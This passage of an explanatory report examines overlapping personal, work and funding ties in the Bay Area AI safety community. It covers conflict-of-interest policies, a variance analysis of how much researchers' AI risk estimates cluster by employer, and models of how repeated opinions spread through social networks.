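Karnofsky's overlap score with these three people, using the formula from the Indian villages, is 9 ÷ (3 × 4) = 0.75. The lowest possible score is 0.25. His score across everyone he knew would almost certainly have been lower, because a disclosure page lists people whose ties overlap.

Open Philanthropy presented the closeness as a benefit, predicting on its grant page that a shared city and existing informal relationships "will contribute to productive communication" between the two organisations. That is plausible, since the grant was mainly meant to gain a say in how OpenAI handled safety, and people listen more readily to someone they know. Open Philanthropy also said it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the AI organisations most suitable to get close to, "based in large part on the views of our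 technical advisors". Two of its technical advisers worked at OpenAI. They may not have been the ones it asked, and OpenAI was an obvious choice anyway, but a reader can't tell how independent the advice was.

The page also contains some evidence about beliefs. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might be too dangerous to share. By 2017 it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", citing OpenAI's statement that it expected eventually to keep some technologies private for safety reasons. Housemates persuading each other might well have brought the two organisations' positions together, but so could public criticism or OpenAI's own research. One sentence from OpenAI's website is also weak evidence of what its staff believed.

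Open Philanthropy had disclosed a smaller overlap in an earlier grant. Dario Amodei was one of its scientific advisers while he sat on the panel that reviewed AI safety proposals for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose grant programme Open Philanthropy later helped fund. This overlap was deliberate, because Open Philanthropy had wanted to be involved in the selection.

Anthropic later connected many of the same people. The Amodei siblings left OpenAI in late 2020 to found it with colleagues. Moskovitz invested in its first funding round, separately from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman report that he worked there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He then led development of the version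 Anthropic announced in February 2026.

In an interview quoted in *Who, in practice, pulls the EA-world fire alarm?*, Karnofsky called himself "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be" about Anthropic, because his wife was its president and they had equity in it. He later wrote on the EA Forum that he had not meant to say the conflict "isn't affecting my views", and declined to say exactly how much equity his wife had.

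Lichtenberg found in Anthropic's filings for its share sale that Daniela Amodei held about 241 million shares, including about 264,500 options and stock units belonging to her husband, Karnofsky. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company whose first members are the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. The filing makes the family's financial interest far clearer than it was in 2017. It does not show whether anyone in the family changed another's mind about AI. Karnofsky has said that people sometimes infer his opinions from his marriage.

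The February 2026 policy that Karnofsky worked on recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. In a comment that Transformer quotes, Karnofsky pointed out that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could therefore own no Anthropic shares and still hope for donations from Anthropic employees.

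### What disclosure and recusal can fix

Foundations use disclosure and recusal to keep personal ties from deciding who gets money. Disclosure means telling other decision-makers, or the public, that a tie exists, and recusal means taking the connected person out of the decision. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) requires disclosure and bars directors, advisers and staff from any decision in which they have a conflict.

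AI safety funders have usually been more permissive, because they expect conflicts to be common. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that ruling out grants to people its staff knew would mean missing "some of our best chances at impact". Staff had to disclose relevant relationships internally, and those who approved grants took them into account. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants in the same field, would also let few conflicts block a grant. It would, however, require a fund member to withdraw if they were in a romantic relationship with an applicant or had been within the past year.

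Open Philanthropy also stopped publishing most relationship disclosures in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant. It removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, and kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding a grant. The OpenAI case may therefore look exceptional partly because its disclosure stayed online, and the lack of similar disclosures since 2017 doesn't mean that such ties became rarer.

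The *Conflict of Interest Policy* at its successor, Coefficient Giving, is more detailed. Grant investigators there must update, at least once a year, a list of relevant family members, partners, close friends, financial supporters, past employers and mentors. The legal team then recommends a remedy, ranging from telling the other approvers to full recusal. The list doesn't name housemates, although a final catch-all category would cover them. *COI policies for grantmakers*, a 2023 set of suggestions, proposes treating housemates and coworkers as "moderate" conflicts and partners and close family as "high" ones. It would let grantmakers step aside without giving details of their private lives.

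These measures work best against favouritism in a single decision. Suppose a grantmaker lives with the head of a research group that applies for money. She can step aside from the vote, but months of conversation at home may already have convinced her that the group's line of research is the most promising, and she may have convinced her colleagues. They could then approve the grant because of her opinion, even though she took no part in the decision. Her opinion might be right, since living with an expert is a good way to learn about a subject.

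Recusal also requires someone else who is competent to decide. Under Coefficient Giving's policy, the remedy will depend partly on "the availability of reasonable alternative reviewers", and in a small field the alternative reviewer may know the applicant too. Disclosure doesn't require another reviewer, but it leaves readers to guess how far to discount what they are told. Both apply mainly to decisions about money and jobs, not to published forecasts.

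### Why the ties stack up

High rents push people into shared houses, and living near work saves time, so colleagues are natural housemates. The field is also small. If only a few hundred people in the Bay Area do technical AI safety work, someone who wants to live with or date a person who understands their job has few candidates who aren't past, present or potential colleagues. Transformer calls the tight network unsurprising for that reason, noting that the field worked almost alone for nearly a decade.

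Hiring adds to this because checking strangers takes time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that when a random person applies, "I'm like, 'Well, now I have to vet you.'" Vetting someone he already knew was much easier. Saving that time helps, especially at a small organisation that can't run a long search. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared three months of work on the most advanced AI to three years in the rest of the world, and people who feel that rushed will tend to hire those they already trust. But employers who hire from among their friends are also likely to hire people whose opinions that circle already knows and finds reasonable.

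Grantmakers get a similar benefit. Coefficient Giving's policy describes staff members' close ties to grantees as a source of "useful context and information" as well as conflicts. A grantmaker who has known a researcher for years can tell whether a failed project was a good idea that didn't work out or a sign of carelessness, which is hard to learn from an application form. Equally able applicants whom the grantmaker doesn't know have to prove their ability without that history.

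### Academic couples and company towns

Much of this also happens in other professions. Academics form couples so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs at the same institution has a name, the "two-body problem". They also hire former students and review their friends' papers. However, a physicist can usually send a paper to a journal whose reviewers live in other cities and apply for money to a government agency whose staff she has never met. AI safety researchers have some of those outside checks but use them less. As Transformer describes, some publish first or mainly on LessWrong, and government agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research.

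Ties like these overlapped more completely in company towns. In Pullman, Illinois, in the 1880s and 1890s, a maker of railway carriages was both the main employer and the landlord, and when it cut wages without cutting rents, its workers went on strike. No organisation has that kind of control over the Berkeley community. Landlords there are mostly outsiders, people can choose among dozens of employers, and a software engineer who loses a safety job can find work at a company with no connection to the field. Funding comes closest, since a non-profit researcher who changes employer may still depend on the same donor.

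The community's friendships, offices and funding connect people who are supposed to check on one another. The people who build AI models, test them and pay for the testing may share friends and former employers. Other fields have personal ties too, but a dispute between married physicists, for example, rarely affects whether a dangerous product goes on sale. These connections may matter less as more people arrive from elsewhere. Applications to the MATS training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Berger told Smith that many of Coefficient Giving's staff come from outside effective altruism. But many newcomers still enter AI safety through MATS and similar programmes, which depend on the same small group of donors.

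## How correlated the beliefs are

People who share houses, offices and funders have many chances to influence one another, but they don't necessarily have similar views on AI. The relevant surveys are small or crude. In a 2021 survey, staff at MIRI, a Berkeley organisation, were far more pessimistic than the other respondents, while people at other employers differed from their colleagues about as much as from anyone else. Effective altruists in the Bay Area have cared more about AI than those elsewhere, though many didn't rank it highly. Among the field's leaders in 2026, most estimates of when advanced AI will arrive fall within a few years of each other, but estimates of the danger range from 5% to 95%.

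### Three meanings of "correlated"

Suppose four housemates have median timelines of 2028, 2032, 2040 and 2055. A company releases an impressive model, and each housemate moves their median two years earlier. Their views have changed together, but they disagree as much as before. Four people next door have all said 2033 for years, and any changes they make are small and unrelated, so their views are similar but don't move together.

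"Correlated" can also mean that one belief predicts another. If people with short timelines tend to think alignment is hard, the two beliefs are correlated, even if those people have never met.

Each meaning of "correlated" requires different data. Measuring similarity requires one round of answers and a record of who belongs to which group. Measuring shared change requires asking the same people repeatedly. Finding out whether one belief predicts another requires only two questions per person. Nearly all the published surveys were conducted once or asked different people each year, so they provide much better evidence of similarity than of shared change.

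### Intraclass correlation

The usual measure of similarity within groups is the *intraclass correlation*. It divides the variation in people's answers into differences between groups and differences among members of the same group:

intraclass correlation = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

An intraclass correlation of 1 means that everyone in a group gives the same answer, and 0 means that colleagues' answers are no more alike than strangers'. Values in between show how well one person's answer predicts a colleague's. If the correlation is 0.6 and one employee's answer is 30 percentage points above the overall average, the best guess for another employee of the same organisation is 18 points above it (0.6 × 30). An estimate can also be slightly negative, which researchers usually treat as zero.

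The result depends on which groups the researcher compares, and it leaves the cause of any similarity open.

### Five employers in 2021

The best public data for this calculation come from Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He published their answers without names but included their employers when they had given them.

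Question 2 asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. This is close to asking how hard alignment is, although the answer also depends on whether anyone builds very capable AI.

Of the 44 respondents, 27 named an employer. Ten of those 27 worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that has since closed. The other four employers were all in the Bay Area.

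| Employer | Answers | Mean | Lowest and highest | Sum of squared distances from the employer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 0.80 | 0.66–0.98 | 0.0976 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 0.39 | 0.15–0.63 | 0.1152 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 0.35 | 0.06–0.50 | 0.1291 |
| FHI | 10 | 0.27 | 0.10–0.56 | 0.3448 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.21 | 0.02–0.30 | 0.0725 |

The least worried person at MIRI gave a higher probability than the most worried person anywhere else.

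The share of the variance that goes with employer takes three steps to work out:

1. The 27 answers average 0.374. Squaring each answer's distance from that average and adding up the results gives 1.9493.
2. Doing the same with each answer's distance from its own employer's average gives 0.7592, the total of the last column.
3. The remaining 1.1901 comes from differences between employers. Since 1.1901 ÷ 1.9493 = 0.61, employer accounts for about 61% of the variance.

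That percentage is a little generous, because the averages of small groups differ by luck. If someone dealt the same 27 answers at random into groups of these sizes, "employer" would still account for about 15% of the variance on average (4 ÷ 26). The intraclass correlation corrects for this:

1. Dividing 1.1901 by 4 (one less than the number of employers) gives 0.2975. Dividing 0.7592 by 22 (the number of people minus the number of employers) gives 0.0345, which is the variance within employers.
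2. The difference between those two figures, divided by the typical group size, is the variance between employers. Because the groups are uneven, the typical size is 5.074 rather than the plain average of 5.4. It comes from (27 − 181 ÷ 27) ÷ 4, where 181 is the sum of the squared group sizes. The variance between employers is then (0.2975 − 0.0345) ÷ 5.074 = 0.0518.
3. The intraclass correlation is 0.0518 ÷ (0.0518 + 0.0345) = 0.60.

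The result is almost the same for the other question, about the risk from humanity not doing enough technical safety research. Employer accounts for 58% of the variance in the answers, with an intraclass correlation of 0.57.

### MIRI and everyone else

An intraclass correlation of 0.60 is high for a matter of opinion, but nearly all of it comes from MIRI, so it doesn't show that respondents at each organisation tended to agree with one another. Without MIRI's five respondents, employer accounts for only 11% of the variance, slightly less than the 14% that random groups would produce on average. The intraclass correlation falls to −0.06, effectively zero, and to 0.07 for the other question.

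Location didn't matter much either. The 12 respondents at the other three Bay Area employers averaged 0.29, and the ten at FHI, more than 5,000 miles away, averaged 0.27. Answers varied about as much within the Bay Area group as at FHI, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.20. If social ties across the Bay Area had drawn everyone there towards one opinion, their answers should have been more alike.

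So only one of the five organisations in the survey, MIRI, has a distinctive view. Its difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the usual assumptions, random grouping would produce differences between employers as large as these about twice in ten thousand tries. But 27 people at five employers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and a standard 95% interval for the 0.60 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

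The interval is also reliable only if respondents were typical of their employers, which they may not have been. Bensinger warned that people's views could have affected whether they answered. About 17 of those he asked worked at MIRI, but only five respondents said they did. If the other 12 would have averaged 0.40, MIRI's true mean was 0.52, not 0.80. Some of the 12 may have answered without naming their employer. Four of the respondents who gave no employer put the risk at 0.8 or higher, and if they worked elsewhere, MIRI was less unusual than it looks.

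The answers were shaky. One CHAI respondent said a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could shift their answer by tens of percentage points. An FHI respondent who answered 50% thought a narrower reading of the question might lower that figure to 15%. Such noise makes colleagues' beliefs look less alike than they are, so a modest similarity at the other four employers could have gone undetected.

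The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Respondents to another survey, sent to several of the same organisations at around the same time, gave a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, compared with 30% for Bensinger's second question. The survey with the lower median had a list of answers to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led people to choose lower numbers. It also went to more groups whose main topic was not advanced AI.

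Bensinger had expected more agreement. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers across MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and FHI would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave more than 10% on the closest question. He attributed this at least partly to changes in the field since 2017, but also thought it cast doubt on his original claim. People inside a community may overestimate how much others share their views, especially if the colleagues they talk to most are unusual.

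### The Bay Area and everywhere else

The annual surveys of effective altruists have far more respondents but a vaguer question, about how high a priority various causes should have. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still give AI top priority because the stakes are so high.

McCormick reported that 62.7% of Bay Area respondents in 2017 called AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% of respondents elsewhere. Bay Area residents made up 3.7% of the sample but 9.6% of the people who put AI first, so they were about 2.6 times as likely as the average respondent to put AI first.

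The difference is probably real, but the Bay Area figure comes from only about 50 or 60 people. McCormick's post gives p = 0.01, while the survey team gives p < 0.00001 in a reply below it. The first value is about right for a group of that size. A commenter objected that significance tests can mislead when the sample isn't random, and the team agreed that some scepticism was warranted.

Although the Bay Area average was higher, respondents there agreed with each other only slightly more often than respondents elsewhere did. Two Bay Area respondents picked at random would have been on the same side of the question 53% of the time (0.627² + 0.373²), compared with 51% for two respondents from elsewhere. More than a third of Bay Area respondents didn't consider AI a top or near-top priority, even though they lived where people talked about it most.

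Later surveys published less detail about the Bay Area:

- **2018:** AI was the top priority for 20.3% of Americans, 21.6% of Germans and 14.0% of Britons. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* notes that Americans had a reputation for caring more about such risks because of the San Francisco hub, but their support for AI was close to the worldwide 19.3%.
- **2019:** Bay Area respondents gave their highest ratings to AI risk and global poverty, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. Those in Oxford favoured research into which causes matter most, followed by AI risk and biosecurity. In New York and Boston, the top two were global poverty and climate change.
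- **2020:** The Bay Area rated AI risk higher than Chicago did, and higher than the smaller cities did as a group. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports that Oxford also rated it higher than Chicago.
- **2022:** Britain leaned more than the United States towards causes such as AI and biosecurity, relative to global health and mental health. The gap in Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* was statistically significant but fairly small.
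- **2024:** On the same kind of score, *EA Survey 2024* puts Britain about 0.18 points above the United States, where the standard deviation within each country was around 1. At that size, knowing which of the two countries someone lives in accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

The Bay Area was therefore ahead of most places on AI in 2017, 2019 and 2020, but Oxford was similar. Both places had many organisations working on long-term risks, so social ties or jobs could explain this equally well. Bay Area residents in general may also think about AI differently. A Carnegie Endowment survey of the Californian public (2025) found notable differences between the Bay Area and the rest of the state.

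Engagement predicted people's priorities better than location did. In 2024, highly engaged respondents would have given 38.9% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, a category that includes global catastrophes, while less engaged respondents would have given 29.7%. The highly engaged also rated AI risk higher. The survey's top levels of engagement cover activities such as attending conferences and working at an effective altruist organisation, so they are a rough proxy for ties to other members. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to attend those conferences and take those jobs.

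Support for prioritising AI also grew across these surveys. The share of respondents who thought AI should get no resources fell from about 16% in 2014 and 2015 to about 6% in 2017. By 2024, about 70% of respondents worldwide considered AI a top or near-top priority, a larger share than in the Bay Area seven years earlier. Different people answered each time, so some of the change may come from sceptics leaving and enthusiasts joining rather than from people changing their minds.

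### AI safety leaders in 2026

The most recent figures for the field's leaders come from a survey of attendees in February 2026, shortly before the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people working on threats to humanity. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

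| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

Half of the leaders' median timelines fall within a five-year window, but individual forecasters are much less certain than this agreement suggests. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the middle 80% of his forecast for superintelligence between 2027 and 2195.

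The leaders disagreed more about the danger. Nine of the 59 gave a probability of 70% or higher, while a quarter gave 14% or less. Part of this gap comes from the wording, since some respondents didn't count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation. With 59 people, a correlation that weak could be due to chance.

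Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to preventing misaligned AI from taking over, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Those with shorter timelines leaned towards devoting more, so priorities seem to have varied with when people expected AGI.

One critic complained of an echo chamber, saying the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, circulated memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then polled the attendees. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and threats to humanity. An organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group, but thought many had answered before reading the memos. If the critic is right about the invitations, the range of opinion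 in the field is wider than the table suggests.

### AI researchers at large

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, and their concerns look quite different from those of researchers who do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

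The survey ran in June and July 2024, so the answers are more than two years old. The analysis includes only about 4% of the 99,516 people invited. The question measures what people worry about most, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might still name misinformation as their top worry, because it is already happening.

A more recent survey suggests that alarm has spread. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They were different people answering a different question, so the result can't show how many researchers changed their minds.

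Timelines also vary more outside the safety field. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation ran from roughly 2045 to after 2120. The survey predates two years of rapid progress, and full automation is a harder milestone than automating 90% of jobs. Even so, the gap between a 75-year range and a five-year one is too large for the definition alone to explain convincingly.

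Whether a group's beliefs look correlated depends on whom the group is compared with. Among the 22 respondents from 2021 who worked somewhere other than MIRI, employer made no difference to the answers. If 22 ordinary AI researchers had also answered, with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, treating the safety people and the outsiders as two groups would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.57. The safety people would then look like a group with a shared view, even though their answers had not changed.

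### Wide disagreement between two forecasters

Individuals can differ widely even when group averages agree. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

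The gap between 2027 and 2040 is partly due to definitions, because full automation includes physical work and could come well after superintelligence. The probabilities are easier to compare. Going from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds) would take evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong. The forecasts differ because Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI systems could speed up AI research enormously without more computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak.

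Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he had thought. Both considered the situation extreme enough to need a serious plan, whichever of them was right. They agreed only partly on strategy, because Erdil still thought it was too early to pause.

Erdil also disagreed about timelines with a colleague when he worked at Epoch AI. He and Matthew Barnett recorded a long conversation, *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, in which Barnett described the two of them as being at opposite ends of the range of opinion there. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. Two people chosen for a debate aren't a representative sample of their workplace, but the example shows that colleagues can discuss a question at length and remain decades apart.

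People on different sides have nevertheless moved toward shorter timelines. In April 2025 Erdil argued on Patel's podcast that AGI was three decades away, in the mid-2050s. His 2040 median is much earlier, though the milestones may not be the same. Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that current models were less useful because they couldn't learn on the job. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

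Paul Christiano, whose ties to others in the community go back at least to the shared house of 2017, has also become more alarmed in public. In September 2026, when several prominent researchers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Two months later he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, also in September 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

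Public statements like these are weak evidence that people's beliefs changed together. People often speak out at the same time because someone organised it or because the first speaker made it easier for others, and they may have changed their minds months earlier. News outlets also have little reason to report that a researcher's forecast has stayed the same.

### Who is tied to whom

None of these surveys recorded the respondents' ties to each other. Bensinger published employers, one of the five layers of ties, and the effective altruism surveys published cities. Neither shows whether two respondents were housemates, close friends or former partners, or depended on the same funder. A survey of whom people defer to on timelines comes closer, but it measures trust in someone's judgment, not whether people live or work together.

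The gap could bias the results in either direction. If an OpenAI employee and an Open Philanthropy employee lived together and held the same opinion, the calculation by employer would count their agreement as a similarity between strangers, which would make employers look less important. If MIRI's staff also lived together, some of the similarity attributed to their employer might come from sharing a home.

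A better survey would ask people for their forecasts and for the names of those they live with, work with, date, fund and spend time with. A sample of 50 shared houses with four people each would be enough to estimate an intraclass correlation of 0.2 to within about 0.15. But those 200 people would be a large share of a community that may have only several hundred members, and many of them might not want to name their partners and friends while also giving their opinions about their employers' work. To measure whether connected people's beliefs change together, the researcher would also need to persuade the same people to answer again after the next big AI release.

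## Learning from friends and deferring to them

If connected people's forecasts are correlated, one reason may be that they treat each other's opinions as evidence. This is often sensible. Someone who tests AI models all day knows things that her housemates don't, and they would be wrong to ignore her. But people who learn this way can give one friend's opinion more weight than they intended, or count five friends' opinions as independent when all five came from the same person.

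### The DeGroot model

The statistician Morris DeGroot set out the standard model of this kind of learning in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, normally including themselves. The weights never change. In symbols, p(t) = T p(t − 1), where p(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs after round t. Each row of the matrix T contains one person's weights, which add up to 1.

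Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain where this leads. If everyone can hear from everyone else, at least through a chain of other people, and at least one person gives some weight to their own view, the whole group ends up with the same belief. It is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and a person's weight in it is their *influence*. When people split their attention equally among their contacts and all attention is mutual, influence is proportional to the number of contacts. The rule also works for ties of different strengths, as long as each tie is equally strong in both directions:

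influence = total strength of one person's ties ÷ total strength of everyone's ties

A person's weight on their own opinion counts as a tie to themselves.

Suppose five friends compare timelines. Ana's median is 2030, and the other four say 2050. If everyone adopts the average of all five medians, the group agrees on 2046 after one round.

Now suppose that Ana is also a colleague and funder of each of the others, who are only friends with one another. If every tie carries the same weight, and people give their own opinion the weight of one tie, Ana's total is 13 (1 for herself and 3 for each of her four friends). Each of the others has a total of 7 (1 for themselves, 3 for Ana and 1 for each of the other three). The five totals sum to 41, so Ana's influence rises to 13/41, or about 32%, and the group settles on about 2043.7.

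| Round | Ana | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2030.0 | 2050.0 |
| 1 | 2048.5 | 2041.4 |
| 2 | 2042.0 | 2044.4 |
| 3 | 2044.3 | 2043.4 |
| Eventually | 2043.7 | 2043.7 |

Ana's estimate and her friends' estimates move past each other at first because the extra ties also make her listen more to them. If she gave half the weight to her own opinion and split the rest equally, her influence would be 6/13, or 46%, and the consensus would be about 2040.8.

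The example uses work and funding because shared housing works differently. If Ana lived with each of the four, they would also live with one another. When all five share a house, an office and a friendship, their ties are equally strong and everyone's influence returns to 20%. But the housemates may give less attention to outsiders. Someone with one tie to each of four housemates and four outside contacts gives 44% of their attention to the outsiders (4/9). With three ties to each housemate, that share falls to 24% (4/17).

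The model predicts that friends will eventually agree completely, but they don't. Two colleagues at Epoch AI discussed timelines at length and still disagreed widely. People keep getting new evidence of their own, and many keep giving some weight to their original view. The model is more useful for predicting whose opinion a group will drift towards.

### Do extra layers add weight?

The 32% figure for Ana's influence depends on the assumption that three ties bring three times as much attention as one. If they bring only one and a half times as much, her influence is 24% and the consensus is about 2045.2.

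There is a good reason to doubt the assumption. In the usual justification for averaging opinions, which Golub and Jackson describe, listeners weight each opinion by how accurate they expect it to be. Living with a listener doesn't make a forecaster more accurate. It does let the listener learn how careful the forecaster is, but that could lower the weight as easily as raise it.

Field experiments are also evidence against simply adding up the layers. In the Indian villages, Chandrasekhar and colleagues summed every kind of tie people had named into one network. Centrality in that network predicted only about a third as many extra calls as centrality in the advice network, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

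*Multiplex Networks Provide Structural Pathways for Social Contagion in Rural Social Networks* (Shi, Airoldi and Christakis, 2025) mapped 11 kinds of relationship in 110 Honduran villages. Health workers had visited 2,439 households there over 22 months to advise on pregnancy and infant care. Ties between closest friends helped some of the new knowledge and attitudes to spread, because they provided routes through the village that other relationships didn't. Where two kinds of relationship connected the same people, the paper treats them as redundant channels.

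Both experiments measured how far something spread, so they are only indirect evidence of how much weight people give each other's opinions. They suggest that the kind of tie matters more than the number of ties.

Overlapping ties may still make a prediction more persuasive to people who don't discount repetition, because a friend who is also a colleague has more chances to repeat it.

Who speaks first may also matter. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, extends the DeGroot model to groups in which many people start with no opinion. In this model, a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about the subject through them. Someone who often welcomes newcomers to Berkeley could therefore have a large effect on the consensus without knowing more than anyone else.

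### One opinion heard five times

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". The repeats can come from different people. Suppose Ana, who says 2030, talks separately to four friends who each started at 2050. Each friend gives equal weight to her view and their own, and now says 2040. A newcomer asks all five people and averages their answers to get 2038, whereas their original opinions averaged 2046. Ana's opinion makes up 60% of the newcomer's estimate, 20% directly and 40% through her friends.

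Double counting can also make people far too confident. Suppose someone starts at 50% on whether AI will automate AI research by 2030, and five friends each say 70%. If the friends also started at 50% and reached 70% from independent evidence, the listener should multiply their 7-to-3 odds together, which gives about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. But if all five got the 70% from Ana, the listener should only go up to 70%.

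Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake even when they know exactly how the information overlaps. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated a number and earned more for accuracy. In one task, four computers produced independent estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, and one group of participants saw all four. Another group saw the 12, then its average with each of the other estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work back to the original estimates, which average 7.75. Taking the messages at face value and averaging them gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the group with independent estimates and 9.1 in the group with overlapping ones.

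The overlap significantly shifted answers in nine of the ten tasks, and tripling the reward didn't help. Most people either corrected for the overlap fully or ignored it almost completely. Enke and Zimmermann's appendix gives a median neglect score of 0.68, where 0 means full correction and 1 means none. With only two computers, the median fell to 0.00. Most participants also got the right answer in a version that alternated between overlapping and independent estimates, which drew their attention to the difference.

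Participants with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test made the mistake less often, which is mildly reassuring about a community whose members study reasoning in their free time. But community members face a harder version of the problem because they have no diagram of who has talked to whom.

People may count repeated information more than once even when they have a diagram of who talks to whom. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, put students into groups of four, showed them who could send estimates to whom, and let them exchange estimates for sixteen rounds. In one lopsided network, DeMarzo and colleagues' theory predicted that the four people would have 38%, 7%, 19% and 36% of the influence. The experiment's estimates were 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%. The third and fourth people each spoke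 to two others, but only the fourth spoke to the first, who had the most influence. In a balanced network, where everyone spoke to two people and heard from the same two, influence was roughly equal.

The students' estimates moved closer together, but no group finished with four identical answers. Another team had found that people who listen to many others also gain influence, perhaps because they seem better informed. Brandts and colleagues retested that team's network with 76 students and got results closer to the persuasion bias model.

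Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones. If the same is true of forecasts, people in Berkeley may make too much of agreement among their housemates and too little of agreement among researchers who barely know each other. In Bolte and Fan (2022), participants received possibly redundant signals about their own IQ test results and were worse at recognising a shared source when the news was good. A forecast that makes someone's own work look vital could have a similar appeal, although it is very different from an IQ test result.

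DeMarzo and colleagues also predict that persuasion bias will line up opinions on separate issues along a single spectrum. In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog describes something like this in AI safety. One cluster, around MIRI, LessWrong and PauseAI, combines a high p(doom) with a focus on stopping AI development. Another, around Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic, focuses on practical technical safety. But timelines don't fit neatly on this spectrum, since among the field's leaders in February 2026 they were only weakly related to estimates of the danger.

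### Whom people defer to

Deference means adopting a view because a trusted person holds it. In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 people responded.

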